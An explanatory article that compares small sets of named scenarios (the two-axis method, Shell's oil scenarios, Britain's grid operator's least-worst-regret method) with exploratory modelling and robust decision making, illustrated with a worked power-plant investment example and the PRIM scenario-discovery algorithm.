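# Large scenario ensembles and small sets of named scenarios in technology planning

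## What is a scenario, and when is uncertainty deep?

Scenario planning and exploratory modelling are two methods that energy planners and others use to make long-lived decisions about a technology whose future nobody can predict. In scenario planning, a group writes a few named stories, usually two to six, about how the world might go and asks how its plans would fare in each. In exploratory modelling, analysts run a computer model hundreds to millions of times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which a plan fails.

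A power company that expects new demand in its region may have to commit today to a plant that will run for forty years. Lempert, Popper and Bankes noted in their RAND Corporation study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that official government forecasts of energy production and consumption rarely reach beyond 20 years. Even a perfect 20-year forecast would cover only half the plant's life.

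The company could ask its analysts for a forecast, and they might answer that new demand will be 6 units. It could ask for a probability distribution, which would give every possible level of demand a weight. Or it could ask for a scenario, such as one in which data centres fill the old industrial zone, gas stays expensive, the regulator lets tariffs rise, and new demand reaches 9 units. A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could go, offered as a possibility rather than a prediction.

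A forecast, a distribution and a scenario can each be wrong in a different way. If demand turns out to be 9, the forecast of 6 was wrong. Judging the distribution takes a long run of outcomes, which could show that the analysts' weights were poor. The scenario is wrong only if the events in it could not have happened together. Lempert and colleagues use this standard: some participants may think a scenario extremely unlikely, but none should be able to prove it impossible. Because that standard is easy to meet, a single scenario, which they compare to a one-legged stool, is of little use to the company.

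The word "scenario" has no universal definition, according to Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017) in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*. They describe scenarios as plausible accounts of how the future may develop, built on consistent assumptions. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) argues against calling every description of an alternative future a scenario and says the word is better kept for stories. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) concluded that repeatedly proposing new definitions had not advanced the field, and they assembled theirs from parts of old ones. Lempert and colleagues use the word for one guess about how the world works combined with one choice of strategy, so a single path of demand makes three scenarios if the company has three strategies to test.

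A scenario describes the world, and a *plan* is what the company does in it. A *future* is narrower than a scenario. It is one combination of values for all the uncertain quantities in a model, such as new demand of 9 with a certain gas price and carbon price. A future may be just a row of numbers, without the title and plot that a named scenario has.

### Deep uncertainty

If the company could get a trustworthy probability distribution, it would hardly need scenarios. It could use standard decision analysis, which means working out what each plan leads to in each future, weighting the results by their likelihood, and picking the plan with the best average. Lempert and colleagues argue against relying on this method for long-term policy, but they concede that where its assumptions hold, it is provably "the only logically consistent basis for making decisions." The case for using another method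 therefore depends on those assumptions failing.

Their name for the situation in which they fail is *deep uncertainty*. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the models that describe how the parts of the system affect one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

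They took the phrase from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy but wrote the definition themselves. Related ideas appeared in 1921, when Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and in 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described choices under ambiguous odds.

A well-known dispute over models concerns World3, the simulation behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the early 1970s. World3 tracked population, industry, food, pollution and a single stock of all the Earth's non-renewable resources, including fuels. In its typical runs, growth outstripped the resources and the economy collapsed. Economists objected that the model had no prices. When a fuel becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it or switch to another, which might avert the collapse. Nobody could settle the dispute by experiment because the test would have taken a century.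 The power company faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. One demand model may tie electricity use to income alone, while another accounts for customers cutting back when tariffs rise, and both may fit past data about equally well.

People who agree on the model can still disagree about the odds. Lempert and colleagues give the example of the chance that new technology will make it much cheaper to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. They contrast it with the sensitivity of the climate to those gases, where scientists might agree on a distribution that would convince any reasonable person. For the cost of future technology they see no such prospect. Yet a forty-year gas plant may be a good or a bad investment depending on whether cheap carbon capture arrives. They also expect each party to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. (Whether planners should put probabilities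 on such things anyway is a live dispute.)

Disagreements about values are even harder to resolve. A factory owner and a family living downwind of a proposed coal plant may accept the same figures for how cheap its power will be and how much it will pollute the air, yet still rank the plant differently. Better modelling will not settle that disagreement. In their own study of global sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues scored every model run on four different measures of what makes a future good.

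The definition of deep uncertainty covers both ignorance and disagreement. More data may resolve ignorance, but people can still disagree about how to weigh cheap power against clean air, however much data they have. Analysts facing deep uncertainty may be unable to say which new technology will win and still know a good deal about how successful technologies spread. This knowledge lets them rule out some futures. Without it, every plan would fail in some future, and they would have no basis for choosing between plans.

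### Regret and robust plans

The company can choose among three plans. The numbers here are invented. New demand, D, will be between 0 and 10. The company can build one large plant, which costs 10 regardless of demand. It can build small modules as demand appears, for 2 + 1.2D. Or it can build nothing and buy power from its neighbours, for 2D.

To compare plans without probabilities, Lempert and colleagues use a measure that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. The *regret* of a plan in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available plan would have done:

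regret of plan j in future f = (best performance of any plan in f) − (performance of j in f)

With costs, this is the cost of the plan minus the cost of the cheapest plan in the same future.

| Plan | Cost | Cost at D = 0 | Regret at D = 0 | Cost at D = 10 | Regret at D = 10 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Modules | 2 + 1.2D | 2 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
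| Buy power | 2D | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If no demand comes, buying power costs nothing and the large plant is a waste of 10. If demand reaches 10, the large plant is the cheapest and buying power costs twice as much. The modules are best in neither case. But the most the company can regret choosing them is 4, against 10 for either of the other plans. (In between, from D = 2.5 to about 6.7, the modules are actually the cheapest. A planner who looked only at the two ends would not find this out.)

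Suppose the company's engineers expect demand to average 8 and its accountants expect it to average 2. Each option's cost either rises in a straight line with D or stays flat, so its expected cost depends only on average demand. The engineers will want the large plant, at an expected cost of 10, and the accountants will want to buy power, at 4. The modules have an expected cost of 11.6 on the engineers' odds and 4.4 on the accountants' odds. Both groups could agree on the modules without first agreeing on the odds, if each accepted a slightly higher expected cost than that of its first choice.

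A *robust plan* does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, though it may be best in none. Lempert and colleagues describe it as a plan with small regret in many plausible futures, judged by the different measures of value that the parties hold. This standard is looser than Savage's rule, which is to choose the plan whose worst regret is smallest. They list several faults in Savage's rule, including that an improbable extreme can decide the result.

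The example has the same weakness. If the company rules out demand below 4, the large plant's worst regret drops from 10 to 3.2 while that of the modules stays at 4, so Savage's rule now picks the large plant. Deciding which futures to include changed the answer, even though nobody assigned any probabilities. Regret also depends on which plans are compared. If a fourth plan were added, the regret of the first three would rise in every future where the fourth was cheapest, even though the first three had not changed.

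There are other reasonable ways to score plans, such as relative regret, which divides the shortfall by the best available result, on the reasoning that losing $100 matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. This ratio cannot be calculated in the example at D = 0, where the best plan costs nothing. Some people should not want a robust plan. Lempert and colleagues mention the entrepreneur who will risk a great deal for a small chance of great wealth and cares mainly about the few futures where that is possible. A company that has to keep operating is presumably not in that position.

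### Where the two methods came from

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began describing possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. He called the stories scenarios, a word he reportedly took up when the Hollywood studios nearby switched to "screenplay". In the same period Gaston Berger was developing a similar method in France, but his scenarios described futures worth aiming for and were meant to guide public policy. Pierre Wack started scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and many other large firms took up the practice after the oil shock of 1973. Shell is still the usual example. Lempert and colleagues repeat the story that it reacted faster to the fall in oil prices in the 1980s because its managers had already thought through a similar scenario. Their source is Peter Schwartz, who wrote one of the widely used guides to the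 method, so the story is a practitioner's account and not an independent test.

Exploratory modelling came out of work for the US Army. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) asked why very large computer models had worked well for wind tunnels and nuclear explosions but badly for policy. He answered that engineers can check their predictions by experiment, but nobody can repeat a world war to check a model of combat. Adding detail to such a model makes it look more realistic without making it more valid. He proposed treating each run as a "computational experiment" that shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and using many models where no single one could be considered right. The journal version, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), defined exploratory modelling as using such experiments to help people reason about systems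 with significant uncertainty. Ten years later, Bankes and his two co-authors at RAND combined it with the search for robust plans and published what they described as the first complete application to long-term policy. Computers had only just become fast enough for this procedure, called robust decision making (RDM), which uses the model to find where a plan fails and then to improve the plan.

Choosing between the two methods is harder than their history suggests. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists "minimal exploration of uncertainty" among the criticisms of scenario analysis, and a handful of stories cannot cover as many futures as a million model runs. But a model can produce only the futures its equations allow, and Lempert and colleagues themselves call narratives unmatched for helping people imagine a future unlike the present. It is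 also unclear whether what energy planners have learned applies to advanced AI, where people disagree about how progress works, how soon it will come and which outcomes would be good. There is little direct evidence. Guivarch and colleagues introduced a collection of 13 articles on new scenario techniques, with applications to water, energy, climate, food and land use, but none was about AI.

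## How do planners reason from a few named scenarios?

A power company with three plans and no forecast it trusts can still learn something about those plans in a few days of meetings. In the *two-axis method*, a common approach, planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most to their decision, choose two possible outcomes for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

### The two-axis method

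The company starts by defining the decision it has to make, such as "How should we supply new demand in this region, given that we must commit to something next year?" The group can work out which facts matter to a question this specific, whereas "What will energy look like in 2050?" is too loose to be useful. The participants then list the *driving forces*, meaning outside developments that could change the answer. These might include population, data centres, interest rates, the tariffs the regulator will allow, and how much spare power the neighbouring companies will have to sell.

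Next they rank the forces by importance and uncertainty. Population matters, but most of the people who will live in the region in fifteen years live there now, so every scenario uses the same figure. Tariffs are uncertain, but they affect the income from all three plans about equally. Suppose that data centres and the neighbours' spare power rank highest. In the invented figures below, new demand is either 2 or 9 units, and bought power costs either 1 or 3 per unit instead of the earlier 2. The other two plans cost the same as before. Regret is in brackets.

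| Scenario | New demand | Price of bought power | Large plant | Modules | Buy power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Valley | 2 | 1 | 10 (8) | 4.4 (2.4) | 2 (0) |
| Cold Shoulder | 2 | 3 | 10 (5.6) | 4.4 (0) | 6 (1.6) |
| Good Neighbours | 9 | 1 | 10 (1) | 12.8 (3.8) | 9 (0) |
| Every Grid for Itself | 9 | 3 | 10 (0) | 12.8 (2.8) | 27 (17) |

Then the group writes the stories. In "Every Grid for Itself", data-centre firms fill the old industrial zone because land there is cheap. The same firms have also been building in the next region, and after a cold January the authorities there ban power exports. To write this story, the group has to explain why the data-centre boom and the export ban happen together, and it may notice that its axes are not independent. A boom that brings demand to the company probably also uses up its neighbours' surplus, so "Good Neighbours" is less plausible than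 it looked in the table of four scenarios.

The managers then test each plan against the written scenarios. Buying power is cheapest in two of the four, so a manager who only counted how often each plan was cheapest would choose it. But in the fourth scenario it costs 27, which is 17 more than the best plan. This difference is called regret, and for the modules it is never more than 3.8. The managers may also try to improve a plan, for instance by starting with modules on a site big enough for the large plant.

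The last step is to agree in advance on *signposts*, observable events that will prompt planners to change the plan. Since the large plant is the better choice above about 6.7 units, the company could agree now to reconsider the question once it has signed contracts for 6 units.

### Wack's case for stories

Pierre Wack tried a two-by-two grid at Shell's French company in 1970 and was disappointed with it. His group combined large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil regime (Wack 1985, *Scenarios*). The four scenarios led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another, and managers were no closer to choosing. The power company's table shares some of this problem, with two rows in favour of buying, one in favour of modules and one in favour of the large plant.

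Wack did not blame the managers, because oil executives are used to uncertainty. They must decide whether to spend $50 million on exploration without knowing what the drill will find, but they can draw on geological theory, comparisons with similar rock, and familiar ways to spread the risk. The first scenarios gave them nothing comparable to reason with.

Wack's remedy was to separate what was uncertain from what he called *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges will have extraordinary effects at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. In the oil business of 1971, growth in demand was a predetermined element. Wack's team then considered what the government of each exporting country would want. Oil companies reasoned that Saudi Arabia would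 pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. The team concluded that the Saudi government could not in good political conscience agree to this, because it would earn far more than it could usefully spend. Indonesia, with its large population, could have spent the money but did not have the oil.

The team then wrote up the future that many Shell managers took for granted, in which oil stayed plentiful, and called it the "three-miracles" scenario. Managers who read it could see that their own plans depended on three conditions. First, explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, although Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each province. Second, the producers would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers and leave the proceeds in the bank, where inflation would reduce their value. Third, there would have to be no war, accident or unexpected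 peak in demand, because no spare capacity would remain.

This is the best argument for using stories. An analyst can enter a price of 1 for bought power in any year into the power company's cost formulas, but the formulas don't include a neighbouring government that might have a reason to block the sale. The analyst could add one, but only after somebody had thought of it. Wack also argued that a scenario document is worth little by itself. He wrote that scenarios will be "like water on a stone" unless planners change the mental picture of the business that managers act on.

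The set must therefore be small, because managers can hold only a few scenarios in mind at once. Wack's team showed Shell's top management six scenarios in September 1972. With hindsight, he judged six "far too many" and regretted that they had no proper names. His second article opens with a futurist who also presented six scenarios, which Wack found beautifully written but impenetrable. Wack relied on his own experience of such meetings and did not measure how many scenarios people can remember. His experience also concerns only how many scenarios a planner should present, so an analyst could still run a million futures and then pick three to discuss.

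### What happened at Shell

As the story is usually told, Shell's planners foresaw the 1973 oil shock and the company profited from it. The company itself credits the 1973 scenarios with gains of billions of dollars from refineries and other installations that it sold or chose not to replace (Shell, 2013), but it is hard to know what it would have sold without the scenarios.

Wack's account claims less for the scenarios. Three of the six he presented in 1972 had the oil supply breaking down in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate the agreement on the producers' share. The embargo came two years earlier, in October 1973. Managers had listened to the presentations with interest, but in the months afterward no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Wack's team tried again in 1973, treating a disruption as certain and only its date and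 size as unknown. It added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to show how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Five years was about the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and fifteen about the time needed to pay it off. Wack wrote that the embargo then convinced any managers who still had doubts, so it is difficult to say how many changed their minds because of the scenarios.

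Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, just after the oil shock, and later went through the old scenario books. He reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) that the highest oil price in the January 1973 set was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". He had privately given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12 for the longer term, and he says the actual rise was in line with what they both expected. If he is right, the scenarios anticipated a price rise but underestimated its size.

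The two men also differ about dates. Wack called his 1973 scenarios "The Rapids", after a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, invented the term and that it first appeared in the scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. At least the most quoted image in the story may therefore date from after the embargo. Jefferson is hardly neutral, since he is assessing former colleagues and comes out of the comparison well, but he cites the books by month and page.

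He also describes a scenario that misled Shell. In this scenario, from the 1971 set, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the world's energy. Jefferson connects this work to Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought Shell out in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning at the time, recalled that the scenario work had led directly to the coal and nuclear investments. The planners had changed what managers believed, as Wack wanted, and the company lost money as a result.

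How much scenarios influence a company may have little to do with how accurate they are. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios had far more effect inside the company than the early ones because senior leaders had a larger part in them, though they were perhaps less farsighted. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base decisions on them. Wack's two articles are among the most cited in the field, yet Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, noted that few researchers had investigated his contribution empirically. Shell's experience shows that a few scenarios can influence a large company, but it is weak evidence that they lead to better decisions.

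### Small sets in grid planning today

Electricity grid planners now use small sets of named scenarios to plan very large investments. In Britain the main user is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body that plans the grid and balances supply and demand. NESO's latest estimate is that the grid needs about £89 billion of investment through the 2030s (Reuters, *UK must invest £89 billion to upgrade power grid, operator says*, 2026).

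NESO's scenarios still use two axes, though the axes have changed. They were affordability and sustainability in 2014, and flexibility of demand and the mix of hydrogen and electricity in 2024, according to the method document for NESO's *Future Energy Scenarios* (2025). The 2024 edition had three named "pathways" (Holistic Transition, Electric Engagement and Hydrogen Evolution) and a slower case, which NESO renamed "Falling Behind" in 2025. The 2025 edition is still current because NESO is moving to a major update every three years.

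Older editions used scenarios that covered a wide range of credible outcomes. The pathways that replaced them in 2024 cover a narrower range, and all three reach Britain's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. They resemble the scenarios Gaston Berger wrote in France, which described futures worth aiming for. A planner who tests a power line only against the three pathways learns how it performs if climate policy succeeds. NESO also considered using a single pathway for the years to 2030. Some of the organisations it consulted objected that this would leave credible routes unexplored if Britain missed its 2030 targets. NESO kept several pathways for 2025 because it judged policy still too uncertain for one, but it kept them close together up to 2030.

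To get from scenarios to a decision, the British operator has long used a version of Savage's rule under the name *least-worst regret*. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) explains the procedure. For each scenario, analysts work out the best year to deliver each grid upgrade. An upgrade whose best year is the earliest possible one in every scenario goes ahead without a further test. If that is true in only some scenarios, the analysts compare the regret of going ahead now with the regret of waiting. The document gives an example with two upgrades and three scenarios, with regrets in millions of pounds:

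| Choice this year | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry upgrade 1, delay upgrade 2 | 102 | 35 | 10 | 102 |
| Delay upgrade 1, hurry upgrade 2 | 51 | 0 | 5 | 51 |
| Hurry both | 153 | 33 | 0 | 153 |
| Delay both | 0 | 3 | 15 | 15 |

(NESO prints 5 for the first row under Scenario C, but its own costs give 10. The result is the same either way.) Delaying both upgrades is the recommendation because it has the smallest worst regret, but this depends entirely on Scenario A. Without A, the worst regrets would be 35, 5, 33 and 15, and the recommendation would be to hurry upgrade 2. The power company's example had the same weakness, and NESO is aware of the problem. When a single scenario justifies an upgrade, its analysts vary the inputs to see what drives the result, and they can repeat the test with different weights on the scenarios.

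Britain is phasing out least-worst regret. The method that NESO submitted in March 2025 for its transitional network plan still included it. The energy regulator approved that method the following year, but its letter, Ofgem's *Approval of the Second Transitional Centralised Strategic Network Plan (tCSNP2) Refresh Methodology* (2026), mentions work to strengthen the treatment of uncertainty, so the final version may differ in detail. For the permanent plan, NESO wants to use a single pathway in the near term, but regrets can't be compared across scenarios when there is only one. NESO therefore commissioned a study of the alternatives, which recommended a method that assigns probabilities to the scenarios. Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) accepted the framework for the permanent plan but gave NESO until the end of 2027 to propose how it will test its choices against different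 costs, delivery dates and market conditions.

For the coming winter, by contrast, the same operator tests thousands of combinations of demand, weather and generation, according to LBC's *Energy system stable for winter despite overseas gas reliance, analysis finds*. There are long records of British weather and power-station breakdowns, but no such records for hydrogen policy in the 2040s.

Australia's market operator also uses a few named scenarios to plan its grid in the Integrated System Plan, but it gives each one a weight and uses the weights to compare candidate plans. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 1920, issued in 2024, requires the companies that plan regional transmission to prepare at least three long-term scenarios, looking at least 20 years ahead, and allows them to use many more.

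### The pull of a detailed story

Critics of named scenarios object that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. Suppose the power company's managers give the data-centre boom a 50% chance. If it happens, they see a 60% chance that the neighbours have a boom too, and if both happen, a 30% chance of an export ban. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. Each added detail can only lower that number, but the details also make "Every Grid for Itself" easy to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture easily as more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A vivid story may also distract planners from other futures that would hurt the company just as much.

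Practitioners usually reply that nobody should be judging how likely a scenario is. In a film on Shell's website, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says that scenario planning is really about how people make decisions now. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review likewise maintains that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. Wack's articles suggest a better reply. Managers already have a detailed picture of the future in their heads, usually one in which the business keeps growing as before, and only another detailed picture, not a dry list of uncertainties, can make them question it. On this view, vivid scenarios correct a bias that managers already had, and presenting several equally vivid ones keeps managers from fixing on any one of them.

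Wack's own practice fits badly with the claim that likelihood does not matter. By 1973 he was telling managers that the disruption would come and that the futures without one were illusions. This was a forecast of everything except the date and the size, and he used the scenarios to make people believe it. He turned out to be right about oil, but Shell's planners were persuasive about nuclear power too. Nothing in the method would have told a manager in 1973 which of the two to believe. (Whether scenarios improve managers' judgement on average is a question for experiments.)

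Writing several scenarios with equal care does not prepare planners for futures that the scenarios leave out. In each of the power company's four scenarios, demand is either low or high for good. None of them includes a future in which the data centres arrive, use 9 units for ten years and then close, leaving the company with an unneeded plant for thirty years.

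## How does exploratory modelling test a plan against thousands of futures?

Nobody at the power company's meetings thought of data centres that would close again. Exploratory modelling divides the work differently. People decide which quantities could vary and by how much, and a computer works through the combinations. (This closes only part of the gap. A future in which the data centres leave after ten years turns up only if someone has made the year of their departure one of the quantities.)

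The best-known way to choose a plan with exploratory modelling is robust decision making (RDM). Analysts and decision makers first list the uncertainties, the available actions, how those actions lead to results, and the measures of success. The analysts then sample a large ensemble of futures, from hundreds to millions, run every plan in every future and score the results. Next they search the runs for the conditions in which the favoured plan fails. The company revises the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analysts repeat the process with the new version.

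### What goes into the model

Lempert and colleagues sort the ingredients under four letters, XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors outside the company's control that may determine whether its plan succeeds. L stands for policy levers, the near-term actions that make up the candidate plans. R stands for the relationships that link actions and uncertainties to results, and M for the measures the parties use to rank those results. For the power company, X includes new demand and the price of equipment, L covers the three plans, R is the set of cost formulas, and M is cost, perhaps alongside blackouts or air pollution.

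The results of a study are limited by the uncertainties analysts include and the ranges they choose. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018), in *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling*, point out that ranges that are too narrow may leave out an important future, while ranges that are too wide add computing time and lead to conclusions too varied to be useful. Analysts can shorten the list of uncertainties with sensitivity analysis, by varying the inputs and dropping those that barely affect the result. Some uncertainties are paths over time. For example, analysts can model demand over twenty years as a starting level plus two uncertain numbers for how strongly demand responds to economic growth and to electricity prices.

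Historical data can rule out some combinations of input values. An early RAND study compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still uses this example to demonstrate the method. The analysts searched for the most varied set of futures in which the model still reproduced fifty years of economic growth and energy use. They found 1,611, whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. All of these futures fitted the historical record, so the analysts could not have used it to choose which to plan for.

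### Sampling the futures

With two uncertain quantities and ten values for each, the company can run all 100 combinations. Ten quantities would give ten billion combinations, so analysts run a sample. Purely random draws tend to leave gaps. For example, five random draws of demand have about a one-in-three chance of missing the top fifth of the range.

*Latin hypercube sampling* avoids such gaps. To draw five futures, the analysts cut the range of demand, D, into five equal slices and pick a random value within each slice. They do the same for the equipment price, f, a multiplier that equals 1 at today's prices and could end up anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. Then they shuffle the five prices and pair them with the five demands:

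| Future | Slice of D | D | Slice of f | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.3 | 0.96 to 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 2.9 | 1.32 to 1.50 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 5.1 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6 to 8 | 7.6 | 1.14 to 1.32 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 8 to 10 | 9.2 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.83 |

To generate a thousand futures, the analysts would cut each quantity's range into a thousand slices and use each slice in exactly one future. Each further uncertainty would add another column of slices in shuffled order.

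The guarantee covers each quantity separately, but not their combinations. In the table, the highest demand is by chance paired with a low price, and it had only a one-in-five chance of being paired with the highest price slice. Plans often fail under such extreme combinations, so the number of runs matters. Moallemi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from sensitivity analysis of 100 to 1,000 runs per uncertain quantity, or 1,000 to 10,000 runs for ten quantities, but warn that a rule that works in one application may not work in another. Analysts can check afterwards whether part of the sample, or a fresh sample of the same size, leads to the same conclusions.

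### Scoring the plans

Suppose the company favours the modules and has a budget of 12. The modules now cost 2 + 1.2 × D × f, which is the same as before at today's equipment price. To keep the example small enough to check by hand, let D take whole values from 1 to 10 and f take values from 0.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 100 futures.

Analysts can score a plan by its regret in each future, which is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan in that future. With D = 9 and f = 1.3, the modules would cost about 16, buying power would cost 18, and the large plant, which the company can order at a fixed price, would cost 10. The regret of the modules in that future is therefore about 6.

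Or they can set a target and count how often the plan meets it:

share of futures in which the plan meets the target = number of futures in which it does ÷ number of futures in the ensemble

The modules go over budget whenever D × f is more than about 8.3:

| Demand | Over budget when f is at least | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2 |
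| 5 or less | never | 0 |

The modules fail in 24 of the 100 futures and meet the target in the other 76. These shares depend on which futures the analysts included, so 76% is not the modules' chance of success. If the analysts had stopped at f = 1.0, the modules would have failed in 3 of 50 futures, or 6%.

The two scores can also rank plans differently. The large plant costs 10 whatever happens, so it meets the target in all 100 futures, and a company that looked only at the target would build it. But the modules are cheaper in 64 of those futures, and only the regret score reflects that. A common compromise is to count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit.

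### Finding where the plan fails

A list of 24 failures is hard to use in a meeting, and a real study may have thousands. *Scenario discovery* reduces the list to a few conditions. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as using algorithms to identify the future conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision makers can hedge against them. The usual output is a *box*, which sets limits on a few of the uncertain quantities and leaves the others free.

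Two numbers measure how well a box describes the failures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

The box in which D is at least 7 and f is at least 1.1 holds 20 futures, and the modules go over budget in 19 of them. Coverage is 19 out of 24, or 79%, and density is 19 out of 20, or 95%. The one success inside the box is at D = 7 and f = 1.1, where the modules cost 11.24. Analysts also want the box to be easy to understand, which they usually measure by how many quantities it restricts, in this case two.

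The most common algorithm for finding such a box is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It was not designed for planning. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), for example, tested it on clinical data as a way to find groups of patients with unusual outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. For each quantity, try cutting a thin slice off the low end of its range, then try the high end instead. Work out what density each cut would leave.
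3. Make the cut that leaves the highest density.
4. Repeat with the smaller box until it reaches a minimum size, keeping a record of every box along the way.
5. Try pasting slices back onto the final box, and keep any that raise its density.
6. Let the analyst choose one of the recorded boxes.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a little of the data, so one bad cut does limited damage. In the example, the thinnest possible slice is one value of D or one value of f. The first cut is a tie, since removing D = 1 or f = 0.6 gets rid of ten futures and no failures either way. If the algorithm removes D = 1, it goes on to peel away the other low demands and then the low prices:

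| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 24 | 100% | 24% |
| D at least 6 | 50 | 24 | 100% | 48% |
| D at least 7 | 40 | 22 | 92% | 55% |
| D at least 7, f at least 0.9 | 28 | 22 | 92% | 79% |
| D at least 7, f at least 1.0 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 88% |
| D at least 7, f at least 1.1 | 20 | 19 | 79% | 95% |
| D at least 7, f at least 1.2 | 16 | 16 | 67% | 100% |

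(Starting with f = 0.6 leads to the same 20-future box by a different route.) Removing D = 6 is the first cut that loses any failures. It removes two failures and eight successes, which raises density from 48% to 55%. Cutting f = 0.6 instead would have raised density only to 53%.

The procedure gives no reason to choose the 20-future box over the boxes just before and after it. One more cut would raise density to 100%, but the box would then miss a third of the failures. A company afraid of missing a danger would stop peeling earlier than one that wants to avoid false alarms. In *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, Kwakkel (2018) lists as a drawback that PRIM maximises density alone and deals with coverage and ease of understanding only afterwards.

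EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for an open-source software package, runs PRIM on biomass-energy data from a 2010 article by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert. The data contain 882 futures, of which 89 are cases of interest. Peeling away 10% of the remaining futures at a time leads to a box that contains only cases of interest (100% density), but it captures just 51% of them (coverage) and restricts six quantities. An earlier box on the same path restricts four, with 75% coverage and 77% density. One of its four conditions, on the cost of cellulosic fuel, is not statistically significant. Without it, coverage is 76% and density is 72%. The remaining three conditions describe a future in which biomass is scarce, customers barely respond to prices, and the substitute for biomass is expensive.

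Boxes fit some failures badly. In the company's example, the boundary between success and failure is a curve, which a box with square corners can't follow, and the five failures outside the box lie near the curve's two ends. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, built eight artificial shapes with slanted or curved edges to test how well different algorithms recover them. One algorithm could cut at an angle, but it did not outperform the established ones. Its rules are also harder to explain, because a single condition may be a weighted sum of economic growth, fuel price and investment risk. The main established alternative to PRIM is a decision-tree method called CART, which splits the entire sample into boxes. On the biomass data it produced eight boxes, the best of which covered 61% of the cases with a density of 64%.

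PRIM can also return a mediocre box. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) note in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* that it always takes the best next step, so it can get stuck where every small step makes things worse, even if a better box exists elsewhere. If a plan fails in two separate regions, peeling towards one may cut the other away. Analysts therefore set aside the futures in the first box and run the search again on the rest. In the biomass tutorial, 21 cases remained for a second search, which found no box that met the threshold.

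### Turning the box into a scenario

"Demand at least 7 and equipment prices at least 10% above today's" can become a story called "Sold Out". Data-centre firms fill the old industrial zone while similar firms build everywhere else. They all need transformers and switchgear, so the factories have full order books, and the company pays more for each module just when it needs the most of them. The story gives the managers a reason to expect high demand and high prices together, which the sampling did not assume.

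RDM therefore also ends with a few named scenarios. In the two-axis method, the group picks its axes before testing the plans, whereas in scenario discovery the axes come from the test. Each scenario describes conditions in which a particular plan fails, and is specific to that plan. The plan to buy power would need a different scenario, because it goes over budget whenever demand reaches 7, regardless of the price of equipment. Doing more runs hardly changes the practical limit on the number of scenarios. Ter Horst and colleagues repeat the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four regions, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

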